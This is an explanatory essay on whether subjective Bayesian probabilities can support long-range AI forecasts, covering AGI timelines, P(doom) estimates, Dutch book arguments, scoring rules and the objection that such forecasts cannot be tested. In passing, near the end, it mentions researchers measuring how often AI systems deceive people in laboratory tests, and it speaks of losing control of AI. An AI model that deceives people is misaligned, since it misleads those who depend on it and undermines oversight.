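# Bayesian probability and long-range AI forecasts: the case for subjective estimates and the objection that they cannot be tested

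## What an AI forecast claims and what kind of probability it uses

AI forecasters assign probabilities to what artificial intelligence will be able to do, by when, and with what consequences. Weather services and insurers have long records of similar cases, but AI forecasters mostly lack them because the events that interest them have never happened. These events include the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, and of transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters also estimate the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Defenders of these forecasts hold that a probability is a degree of belief, and that anyone who has to make a decision about AI already has one, stated or not. Critics reply that without a record of comparable events, a probability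 is a guess that nothing can refute.

### Dates and catastrophes

Most published AI forecasts concern dates. In this field, a "timeline" is a probability distribution over when a stated AI capability will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI systems and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

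Forecasts of this kind can be checked. At the end of 2027, a company will either have such a system or not, although someone will have to judge what the company would rather do, which is less clear-cut than whether it rained. The forecast for the AI researcher also assumes that governments and companies don't deliberately slow AI development by a substantial amount. If they do, the forecast no longer applies and is neither right nor wrong.

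A forecast's threshold matters as much as its date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, it was 2116. Even with the same threshold, framing the question differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Two timelines that seem to conflict may therefore be answers to different questions. But forecasters can also disagree about the same question. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered the same threshold as Lifland and colleagues and much the same evidence, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below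 50%.

The other kind of forecast is P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term started as an in-joke among rationalists, an online community interested in probability and reasoning. The essay, which is hostile to such estimates, lists some of them: roughly 95–100% from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, 10–20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, 0% from the investor Marc Andreessen, and a mean of about 14% among surveyed AI researchers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a probability of more than 10% within the next decade, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

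Hubinger's figure has a deadline, but many others don't, and it is often unclear how bad an outcome has to be to count as doom. A forecast of doom also differs more fundamentally from a timeline, because if AI does kill everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecast.

### Frequency and degree of belief

The mathematics of probability does not settle what it means to give such an event a probability of 10%. The usual axioms, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, require that no probability be negative, that a certain event have probability 1, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. Philosophers still disagree about what the numbers stand for, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains.

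On one reading, the probabilities in a forecast stand for frequencies. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* gives the example of an urn with 400 white balls and 600 black ones. The probability of drawing a white ball is 40%, and anyone who doubts this can draw a hundred balls and see that about forty are white. The post's next example is the probability that people will land on Mars before 2050. This can't be checked by repeated trials, because the years to 2050 will happen only once and will either include a landing or not.

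A strict frequentist has trouble with any event of this sort. If someone tosses a coin exactly once, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, whether or not the coin is fair. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, who worked out one of the most careful versions of the frequency view, accepted the consequence and held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". On his view, the probability that a single species will die out seems to have no meaning either.

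The other reading takes a probability to be a person's degree of belief in a claim, also called a credence or subjective probability. Bruno de Finetti, one of its founders, defined it through betting. Suppose a bet pays $1 if people land on Mars before 2050 and nothing otherwise. A person equally willing to buy or sell the bet at 45 cents has a credence of 45%. The definition works for one-off events as well as for draws from an urn. But nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man who, at the time of the 1999 solar eclipse, placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. Later writers therefore speak of the price a person regards as fair, whether or not anyone places the bet.

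Credences may differ from person to person, but on this view they must obey the axioms of probability. The standard argument is that someone who breaks the axioms will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. For example, someone might give a 20% chance to AGI arriving by 2035, 30% to its arriving between 2036 and 2045, and only 40% to its arriving by 2045. The first two add up to 50%, so the third is too low. If each bet pays a dollar, a bettor can sell this person the bets on the two separate periods for 20 and 30 cents and buy from them the bet on "by 2045" for 40 cents. The person then loses 10 cents whether or not AGI arrives by 2045. If it does, they collect a dollar on one bet and pay out a dollar on another, and if it doesn't, no bet pays.

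Philosophers call credences that pass this test coherent. The test is weak because a coherent person can still be nearly certain of something absurd, and a P(doom) of 2% is as coherent as one of 95%.

### Revising a credence

Subjectivists usually add a rule for changing one's mind. On learning a piece of evidence, a person should move to the credence that she previously held in the claim *given* that evidence. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic, and the arithmetic is easiest with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 1:4. The rule is:

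posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the credence before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to AGI by 2035. She then learns that AI systems have begun to finish month-long programming projects without help. She thinks this had a 60% chance of happening by now if AGI is coming by 2035, and a 30% chance if it is not. The evidence is twice as likely if the claim is true, so her odds double from 1:4 to 2:4. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two turns the odds back into a probability, 2/(2 + 4), or about 33%.

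Both inputs to this calculation were judgements. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) works through a test for a rare condition, with a prior of 0.5%. The test comes back positive for 99% of people who have the condition and 2% of those who do not. A positive result raises the odds of having the condition about 50-fold, to roughly 1:4, a probability of 20%. A hospital could obtain all three inputs by counting patients, but there is no set of worlds in which AGI arrived by 2035 that a forecaster could check to see how often AI was finishing month-long projects at this stage.

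The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If the forecaster had thought the evidence was four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, she would have ended at 50%. A colleague who thought it equally likely either way would have stayed at 20%, and one who accepted the factor of two but started from 5% would have reached only about 10%. Someone who starts from exactly 0% stays there whatever the evidence, since zero times any factor is zero.

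The size of an update also depends on whether the evidence is new. Three independent developments that each double the odds would take them from 1:4 to 8:4, or 67%, but three reports of the same development should double them only once. Mowshowitz made a related complaint about the revisions of November 2026, many of which followed a report by the evaluation group METR on the pace of progress at Anthropic. He argued that the AI companies had been describing that pace for months, so people should already have made much of the revision.

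Forecasters seldom write the rule out in this form, but Lifland and colleagues came close. Their model simulates many possible courses of AI progress. From METR's report they inferred that AI was already speeding progress up by a factor of about 1.7, and they did a Bayesian update by keeping only the simulations that matched this. Among those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. However, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November, so the new date rests on a small share of simulations that the forecasters had thought improbable. They then looked for reasons why the model had been wrong.

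### Calibration and scores

A person's credences can be coherent and follow Bayes' rule yet still fit the world badly, so forecasters also look at track records. A forecaster is well calibrated if the claims to which she gives 20% come true about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In an early check of this kind, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. When the forecast was 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

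Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 20% cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated. Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Forecasters therefore also use scoring rules, which are formulas for grading a probability once the outcome is known.

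The Brier score is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If AGI arrives by 2035, a forecast of 20% scores (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice today's.)

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. *Proper Scoring Rules* (Cosma Shalizi, 2026) defines it as the negative logarithm of that probability, so the same 20% forecast scores −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and lower is again better. The forecasting platform Metaculus reverses the sign, so 100% on the right outcome earns 0 and 0% on it earns minus infinity (Metaculus, *Scores FAQ*). The two scores differ in practice mainly when a forecaster gives 0% to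 something that then happens. Her Brier score for that forecast is bad but finite, while her logarithmic average becomes infinitely bad and no later successes can repair it.

Both rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster expects her best score when she reports what she believes. Some plausible formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the gap between probability and outcome, rather than the square of that gap, a forecaster who believes 20% and reports q would expect a penalty of 0.2(1 − q) + 0.8q, or 0.2 + 0.6q, so she would do best by reporting zero. When the gap is squared, her expected penalty is lowest when q is exactly 0.2.

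Tools for grading forecasts have existed for a long time, but AI forecasting has few outcomes to apply them to. Sarma and colleagues list this shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Waiting will help with timelines, but much less with P(doom). If Hubinger's decade passes without extinction, people can score every forecast that had the same deadline. But survival is the only outcome anyone could be around to score, and it always gives the best score to the lowest probability. Someone who said 1% would score better than someone who said 20%, even if the danger had been real and humanity had been lucky.

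### Risk and uncertainty

Economists distinguish risk from uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, either by calculation or from past statistics. An insurer who covers ten thousand houses against fire faces risk in this sense. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where the distribution is not known, usually because the situation is too unusual for anyone to form such a group. An example is a manufacturer who must judge whether the public will want an entirely new product.

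Critics of AI forecasts often invoke this distinction, and AGI and extinction plainly fall on the side of uncertainty. But Knight's own view does not fully support them. He added that when only a single instance is at issue, the distinction does not affect how people act, because a person turns an opinion into something like "a successes in b trials" and acts on it as on any other probability. He also thought that one could, within narrow limits, group one person's judgements and see how they turned out, which is roughly what a calibration table does.

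The dispute over AI forecasts involves two questions. The first is whether such numbers mean anything when they are not based on frequencies and, in the case of extinction, no one could record the result. The second is whether, if they do mean something, they are good enough to act on. A P(doom) of 10% may meaningfully report what a well-informed person believes and still be a poor basis for a law or a budget. The Cosmos Institute's complaint that there is "no settlement date" on which anyone tests the estimate is relevant to both questions.

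## The case that subjective probabilities are the only tool available

Much of the case for subjective probability starts from the fact that people have to make decisions about AI before they can find out whether the forecasts were right. A government considering safety tests for AI models, for example, must choose between testing and doing nothing before anyone knows how real the danger is.

### Acting on odds

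Suppose a precaution means a certain loss of 1 but would prevent a disaster that causes a loss of 20, measured in the same unit. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 20p, where p is the probability of the disaster. The precaution is worth taking if 20p is greater than 1, or p is above 5%. Someone who declines it is acting as if the probability were below 5%, even if she has never thought of a number.

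The threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it averts. In *Bayesian Mindset* (2021), Holden Karnofsky gives the example of travel insurance that costs $10 and would refund a $500 airfare, so it is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 2%. He puts the chance at about 1% and doesn't buy. If a precaution would work only half the time, its threshold doubles, so the 5% in the first example becomes 10%.

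Declining the precaution shows only that a person's probability of the loss is below a threshold, not what that probability is, and it shows this only if she accepts the argument's other assumptions. She may think the loss would be smaller than 20, doubt that the precaution would work, or object to it for reasons unrelated to expected losses. An observer who sees only that she declined can't tell whether she had one of these reasons or thought the loss was unlikely.

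To get closer to a number, Karnofsky uses a bet like de Finetti's, with a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. The most a person would pay for the ticket is the low end of her credence, and the least she would sell it for is the high end. For example, he would never pay $80 for a ticket on fully self-driving cars being on sale by 2030, or sell it for $20, so his credence lies between 20% and 80%. If he had to name one number, 50% would not be too crazy. He calls this nearly pure intuition and a starting point for research.

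*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* objects that people can't find precise numerical credences by looking inward, which is strong evidence that they don't calculate them. Karnofsky concedes much of this. The theorems behind expected-value reasoning require only that people act *as if* they had probabilities, much as people eat roughly the same number of calories each day without counting them, and he thinks that real people probably don't manage even that. But this concession does little to weaken the defence, because the 5% threshold follows from the costs, and someone facing the decision can still ask whether she thinks the probability is above or below it.

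Subjective probabilities are harder to use when the possible loss is very large. If the loss is 20,000 times the cost of the precaution, the threshold falls to 0.005%, and nobody can tell by introspection whether their credence in an AI catastrophe is above or below that. Karnofsky describes what he calls "modesty probabilities", where people give 1% or 10% to something they find almost impossible because they don't trust themselves to go lower. If the threshold is 0.005%, such an estimate is enough to justify the precaution, though it wouldn't be if the threshold were 30%. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor raise this concern in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They point out that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would justify drastic measures such as halting AI development. If extinction counts as an infinite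 loss, any probability above zero would justify such measures, as in Pascal's wager.

### Coherence and accuracy

If people's choices commit them to odds, they can at least check those odds against one another. The Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, provides such a check. Suppose a forecaster has 60% credence that AGI will arrive by 2035 and 60% credence that it won't. She will pay 60 cents each for two $1 tickets, one on either outcome. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she spends $1.20 to get back $1.

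In the 1950s, Leonard Savage started from a person's preferences among possible actions, rather than from bets with a bookmaker, and laid down conditions that he thought any reasonable set of preferences should meet. They rule out, for example, choosing vanilla ice cream over chocolate and then switching to chocolate after learning that strawberry is also available. Savage proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if she had a single set of probabilities and a scale of values, and always picked the action with the highest expected value.

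A more recent argument assumes only that forecasters want to be accurate, and doesn't rely on bets or actions. The forecaster who gives 60% both to AGI arriving by 2035 and to its not arriving by then gets a total Brier score of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)², or 0.52, whichever happens. If she had given 50% to each, she would have scored 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.50, in either case. Lower scores are better, so she could have been sure of improving her score without knowing anything more about AI. Pruss explains in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* that this result is general. Under any continuous scoring rule that is strictly proper (proper, with no ties for the best report), every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens.

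A coherent forecast can still score worse than an incoherent one. Someone who gives a 90% chance that AGI arrives by 2035 and a 10% chance that it doesn't scores 1.62 if it doesn't, about three times as bad as the incoherent forecaster's 0.52. The theorems require only that credences be coherent, so forecasters need evidence to choose among coherent credences.

Pruss also doubts that the theorems show as much as their defenders think. He describes a way of valuing bets under which the incoherent forecaster still pays 60 cents for either ticket alone but values the pair at exactly $1, because she is certain that it will return $1. Once she owns one ticket, she will pay at most 40 cents for the other, so no bookmaker can lock her into a loss. She will also reject the accuracy argument, because she will want a scoring rule under which people with credences like hers, as well as people with coherent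 ones, expect their own credences to score at least as well as any others. Pruss proves that under any such rule, some incoherent set of credences has no coherent rival that beats it. He concludes that the accuracy arguments give some support to coherence, but not very much.

Few AI forecasters would defend assigning 60% to both sides of a question, so this dispute mostly doesn't matter to them in practice. A more important assumption is that de Finetti's bettor must name one price at which she will both buy and sell. Karnofsky, with his $100 ticket, would not buy at $80 or sell at $20, and he could refuse to trade anywhere in between. Someone who buys only below $20 and sells only above $80 can't be locked into a certain loss, on this ticket or on the one for the opposite outcome. The Dutch book argument is therefore no reason for her to narrow the gap to a single number, and some philosophers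 accept the whole range as an imprecise probability.

### A finer vocabulary

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, makes a more modest argument, that percentages communicate likelihood more clearly than words do. Suppose some space agencies hire a team to find out whether people can reach Mars by 2050, and the team comes back doubtful. No one objects if its leader calls a landing "unlikely". Reaching Pluto by 2050 is also very unlikely, and so is reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would require unknown physics. The leader therefore needs several grades of "unlikely" and a way to make sure her listeners understand them as she does. Percentages give her a hundred grades in an order everyone already knows. They also help an agency that might act differently at 5% than at 25%, since "unlikely" could mean either.

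Critics object that a figure such as 23% implies more precision than anyone has. Alexander responds by citing studies of superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, where most questions resolve within a year or two. Events that superforecasters give a 23% chance happen closer to 23% of the time than to 20%. This is good evidence that the last digit carries information for the kinds of questions they practise on.

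Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin suspected of bias in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes have been randomly labelled "heads" and "tails", even though the knowledge behind each estimate is very different. Ordinary words work the same way. Alexander answers "no" both when asked whether vaccines cause autism and when asked whether drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of careful studies support the first answer, while the second rests only on the fact that nobody has ever proposed such a link and it would be odd if it were true. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask about that separately.

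This is right about what the number means, but a decision may also depend on how much the estimate is expected to change. Suppose two advisers both put a risk at 10%, and the threshold for acting is 5%. One expects research over the next year to push her estimate close to zero or far above 10%. The other expects to learn nothing. If the danger is more than a year away, only the first adviser has a reason to wait for the research.

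Some people accept that such numbers are useful but deny that they are really probabilities. In reply, Alexander imagines that Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, puts the chance that Joe Biden will be impeached at 17%. The team is well calibrated, other good forecasters working separately would reach a similar figure, and the figure would change sensibly with the news. An oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who picked a number at random. If someone still denies that it is a probability, Alexander is willing to call it a "shmrobability", provided that everyone treats it exactly like a probability. He puts his own shmrobability of AI destroying all humans before 2100 at 20%.

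The last step is weak. Whatever we call the 17%, we trust it because of a record on questions that have resolved, and the 20% has no such record. Forecasters also don't converge on it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a 2022 tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

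Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the numbers improve communication. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. In their view, experts turn vague fears into numbers and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears, so everyone might as well drop the numbers. But the example can also support Alexander. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed that she meant something unusual by it. Narayanan and Kapoor also largely agree with him that people may in principle assign probabilities to unique events, but they think these particular estimates are too poorly justified to guide governments.

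### Judgement that no model removes

A model of AI progress can still depend on personal judgement. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI, along with a model of when it might come. Critics complained that the forecasters had chosen important inputs by intuition. The forecasters replied that the date of AGI matters too much to ignore, and that some of the factors that will determine it can't yet be measured. Any forecast that covers all the relevant factors will therefore contain guesses, and it is better to publish them, so that others can dispute them, than to give a date with no reasons.

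The AI Futures Project repeated the point when it released a new version, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). Data support only some of the inputs, and the rest are "intuitive guesses". Readers who disagree can change the inputs on a website. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wrote that he didn't trust the model all that much, even for timelines, but that he trusted no other single method more.

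Simpler methods need judgement too. The same post extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually. If that continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. The calculation is mechanical, but someone has to judge how much revenue would indicate AGI and whether such growth can last another six years, when every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off. Leaving out a factor because there is no data on it is also a guess, and can be a bad one. For example, a model that omits the help AI gives to AI research in effect sets that help to zero, which is probably wrong.

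Publishing their work has let the forecasters find faults in it. In December 2025, improvements to their model pushed back their median date for the full automation of coding by three to five years, changing their views more than any new evidence about AI had. In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead listed "huge weaknesses" in the method they had been using, which relied on the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. They couldn't say what length would amount to full automation, or whether any finite length would. They added two other methods, one of which estimates how much AI is speeding up programmers at the leading companies.

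The same history shows that the guesses only loosely constrained the answer. A forecast that moves by three to five years because its makers have rethought their equations mostly reflects the equations. Then, in the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

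*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, disputes the idea that a model should include every factor that matters. Titotal fitted two curves to only 11 data points, and both matched about equally well. One predicted that by 2030 AI would manage tasks of unlimited length, and the other predicted tasks of a few months. Adding more inputs that nobody can measure makes this problem worse. Narayanan and Kapoor object more fundamentally that a forecaster needs either comparable past cases or a reliable theory, and that calling an estimate subjective only excuses her from explaining it. If they are right, the argument that judgement is unavoidable shows that an intuitive forecast may have no better alternative, but not that it is good enough to use.

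Karnofsky makes a wider case for putting numbers on judgements. He quotes a debate in the US House of Representatives about a spending bill. One speaker talked about families in need, and another about taking the wages of future generations. A listener can't tell whether they disagreed about what the bill would do or about whose interests mattered more. If both speakers had given probabilities for the bill's effects and said how much each effect mattered, listeners could have seen where they disagreed and later checked the probabilities. The same confusion is easy to find in arguments about restricting AI, where one side may doubt the danger while the other values the benefits less.

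He answers the frequentist's demand for data by saying that most people start out badly overconfident but can become well calibrated fairly quickly with practice. He also points to Alexander, whose yearly predictions on all sorts of subjects are impressively well calibrated, though apparently made without much quantitative data.

But Karnofsky doesn't call subjective probabilities the only tool. He recommends using them mainly for important decisions where the usual rules of thumb give little help, and describes the approach as an early-stage idea with little track record. Relying on it can also lead people to neglect knowledge that is hard to state as a prediction. For example, an experienced person may rightly expect trouble when an employee has two bosses, yet be unable to say what will go wrong or how likely it is.

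### Ignorance and the burden of proof

Some critics refuse to give a number because they think nobody can know. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that no one had much idea of the changes to come when the printing press arrived or the fossil fuel era began. He called extinction from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine, and concluded that society should press ahead.

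Alexander answered him in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would take their ignorance of what it would do as a reason to relax. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance would not help either, because the items on such a list need not be equally likely. Alexander adds that "distant possibility" is itself a vague estimate, which might mean 1% or 33%, his own figure at the time. He thinks that someone who knew nothing should say 50%, and that anyone who goes lower is relying on some knowledge and should say what it is.

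The reply works against anyone who infers safety from ignorance, but it doesn't address Cowen's other point. He argued that people who debate the far future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe destruction than to see how a changed world would work. If that is true, it is a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk, and it doesn't depend on ignorance about the future.

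Many people feel that forecasts of transformative AI are too wild to believe without extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), tries to turn this feeling into a prior. When a founder says that their startup will be the next Google, the enormous number of startups that were not gives a listener a low starting probability. The founder's burden of proof is the evidence needed to raise it. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three. One of his starting points is a report that gave about 20% by 2100, based only on how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and whether they had succeeded. Moving from 20% to two in three, or from odds of 1:4 to 2:1, takes further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, which is a modest burden of proof.

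The burden of proof is much heavier for another of Karnofsky's claims. He gave a 15–30% chance that this is the "most important century", roughly the one that decides what sort of civilisation eventually spreads through the galaxy. After allowing for how early in history we may be living, he arrived at a starting probability of about 1 in 1,000. Raising that to 15% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180. Karnofsky accepts that this leaves something to prove, and offers further reasons to think the century unusual, such as how fast the world economy has grown in the last two hundred years. Stating the burden as a number lets people argue about its size, but the number depends on the starting probability, and people who find the claim wild may not accept his.

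He also warns against refusing to believe anything that sounds wild or isn't backed by expert consensus. No established field studies when transformative AI will arrive, he says, so there is no consensus to defer to. And presumably some people will live in the most important century, and this rule would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't. It would, but if only one century in a thousand qualifies, the rule gives the right answer to everyone in the other 999. Whether to follow it depends on how much worse it is to miss the real case than to raise a false alarm, so the threshold from the first argument matters here too.

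Narayanan and Kapoor can be accused of making an estimate of their own. They advise governments not to restrict AI development, say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, and recommend policies that would be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader commenting on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also hint at a number when they remark that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their cut-off for that label near 0.015%.

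Their best answer is that the two sides have different burdens of proof. A state owes people reasons they can't reasonably reject only when it limits their freedom. Those who want restrictions because of a high P(doom) must therefore justify the figure, while opponents need only show that the justification fails. On this view, a critic can oppose a restriction without believing that the risk is low. But if she claims that restrictions would make extinction more likely, she must defend that estimate too.

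## The objection that these probabilities cannot be tested

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor identify three ways a forecaster can justify her P(doom) to a sceptic. She can cite how often similar things have happened, derive the probability from a theory, or ask people to trust her judgement because her earlier forecasts were accurate. They argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

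### Three ways to convince a sceptic

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents. Their choice of which accidents to include might change the estimate by 20% or so, which they can tolerate. There is no comparable set of past cases for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

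Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroid impact as their example of a theory that works. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can estimate how often large ones occur from the relation between size and frequency. Data from nuclear weapons tests, combined with some physics, show how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a group of forecasts that assume AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption far weaker than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of AGI.

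The remaining reason to trust such an estimate is the forecaster's record. Suppose someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announces, without giving any evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record gives us no reason to believe her, because skill at predicting elections probably doesn't carry over to predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about a superforecaster's P(doom). They add that skill at forecasting rare events such as extinction is hard to measure, and that long-range forecasts take too long to score.

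Their argument applies only to the use of existential risk forecasts in public policy. They don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic activity, and they want more forecasting of AI's test performance and economic effects, where a forecaster can build a relevant track record. In the preface to the October 2026 reissue, they say it is generally good to make forecasts quantitative. Narayanan advises an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys about AI progress.

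The asteroid example also shows that a probability can be well founded even if the event has never happened before. Nobody has recorded an impact that wiped out a civilisation, but people can check each part of the calculation separately. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether people can check any part of P(doom) this way.

### What it takes to refute a probability

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* puts the complaint more strongly. It contrasts P(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown his mistake. But if someone's P(doom) is 30%, no outcome can show that she was wrong, because she gave a 70% chance to AI going well and a 30% chance to it going badly.

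A single outcome can refute a probability only if the probability was 0% or 100%, so it cannot refute a 30% chance of rain tomorrow either. By this standard, Marc Andreessen's 0% is the most refutable figure on the Institute's own list, but the essay dismisses it as a logical impossibility.

People reject other probabilities by collecting cases. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of nine days, and the days are independent, the chance that all nine stay dry is 0.7⁹, or about 4%. For a hundred days, it would be about 1 in 3 quadrillion. Even a hundred dry days wouldn't strictly contradict her forecasts, but they would be so improbable that any sensible person would stop listening to her. The objection to P(doom) therefore has to be that there is no series of comparable forecasts to collect, since a single outcome can't refute a 30% rain forecast either.

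The Institute accepts this for other subjects. It says a superforecaster's 17% estimate for a ceasefire is useful because she has been well calibrated on hundreds of other questions. Not all of those questions were about ceasefires, but we pool them because experience has shown that people who forecast some political events well tend to forecast others well. Nobody has such experience with forecasting extinction.

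A single outcome can still help us judge between forecasts if they are far apart and have a deadline. Suppose one person gives a 95% chance of extinction by 2040 and another gives 1%. If people are still alive in 2040, the first gave that outcome a probability of 5% and the second gave it 99%, so survival favours the second by about 20 to 1. If the forecasts were 10% and 1%, survival would favour the lower one by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99 to 0.90). Survival would therefore count heavily against someone who had been nearly certain of extinction, but would hardly help us choose between Hubinger's figure and a sceptic's.

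The Institute's better argument is that AI researchers have no tested way to turn their evidence into a probability of extinction. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists fed hospitalisation rates into models and then compared the models' predictions with actual deaths. AI researchers can measure how often an AI system deceives people in a laboratory, but they have no tested model that turns the result into a 15% chance of extinction. A forecaster can replace one story of how AI kills everyone with another and raise her estimate from 5% to 7.5%, and the data won't rule out either figure. She could in principle answer this objection by supplying the missing theory, without waiting to see whether humanity goes extinct.

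### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't establish that their estimate of a rare disaster is accurate. Suppose the true probabilities of a large set of events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster, F, always reports the true probability. Another, G, does the same except that she never goes below 1%, so she reports 1% for an event whose true chance is one in a million. F is better, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score. Under the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion.

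These figures depend on the assumption that F and G forecast different events. If they do, G may score better just because she had easier questions or better luck, and it takes an enormous number of forecasts to average out the luck. Tournaments normally give everyone the same questions. F and G then get identical scores on the 99% of events where they report the same probability, and these scores cancel when we subtract one total from the other.

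Only the events below the floor matter. Call the floor ε, here 0.01. Averaged over all events, F's expected advantage in the log score is about ε²/4 per event, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after N events, her expected lead must be about 1.645 times its standard deviation:

N ≈ 1.645² × variance / (expected advantage)²

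This gives 10.8/ε², or about 110,000 events. Under the Brier score the expected advantage is about ε³/3 and the variance about ε⁴/3, so N is 8.1/ε², or about 80,000. Both figures are approximate because the result depends on very few surprising outcomes. Of 100,000 events, about 1,000 would have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those would happen.

A paired comparison therefore needs roughly a hundred thousand events. That is a thousand times fewer than Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the log score and ten million times fewer than their figure for the Brier score, but still far more than any real record contains. The 2022 tournament on existential risk, for example, had 172 questions.

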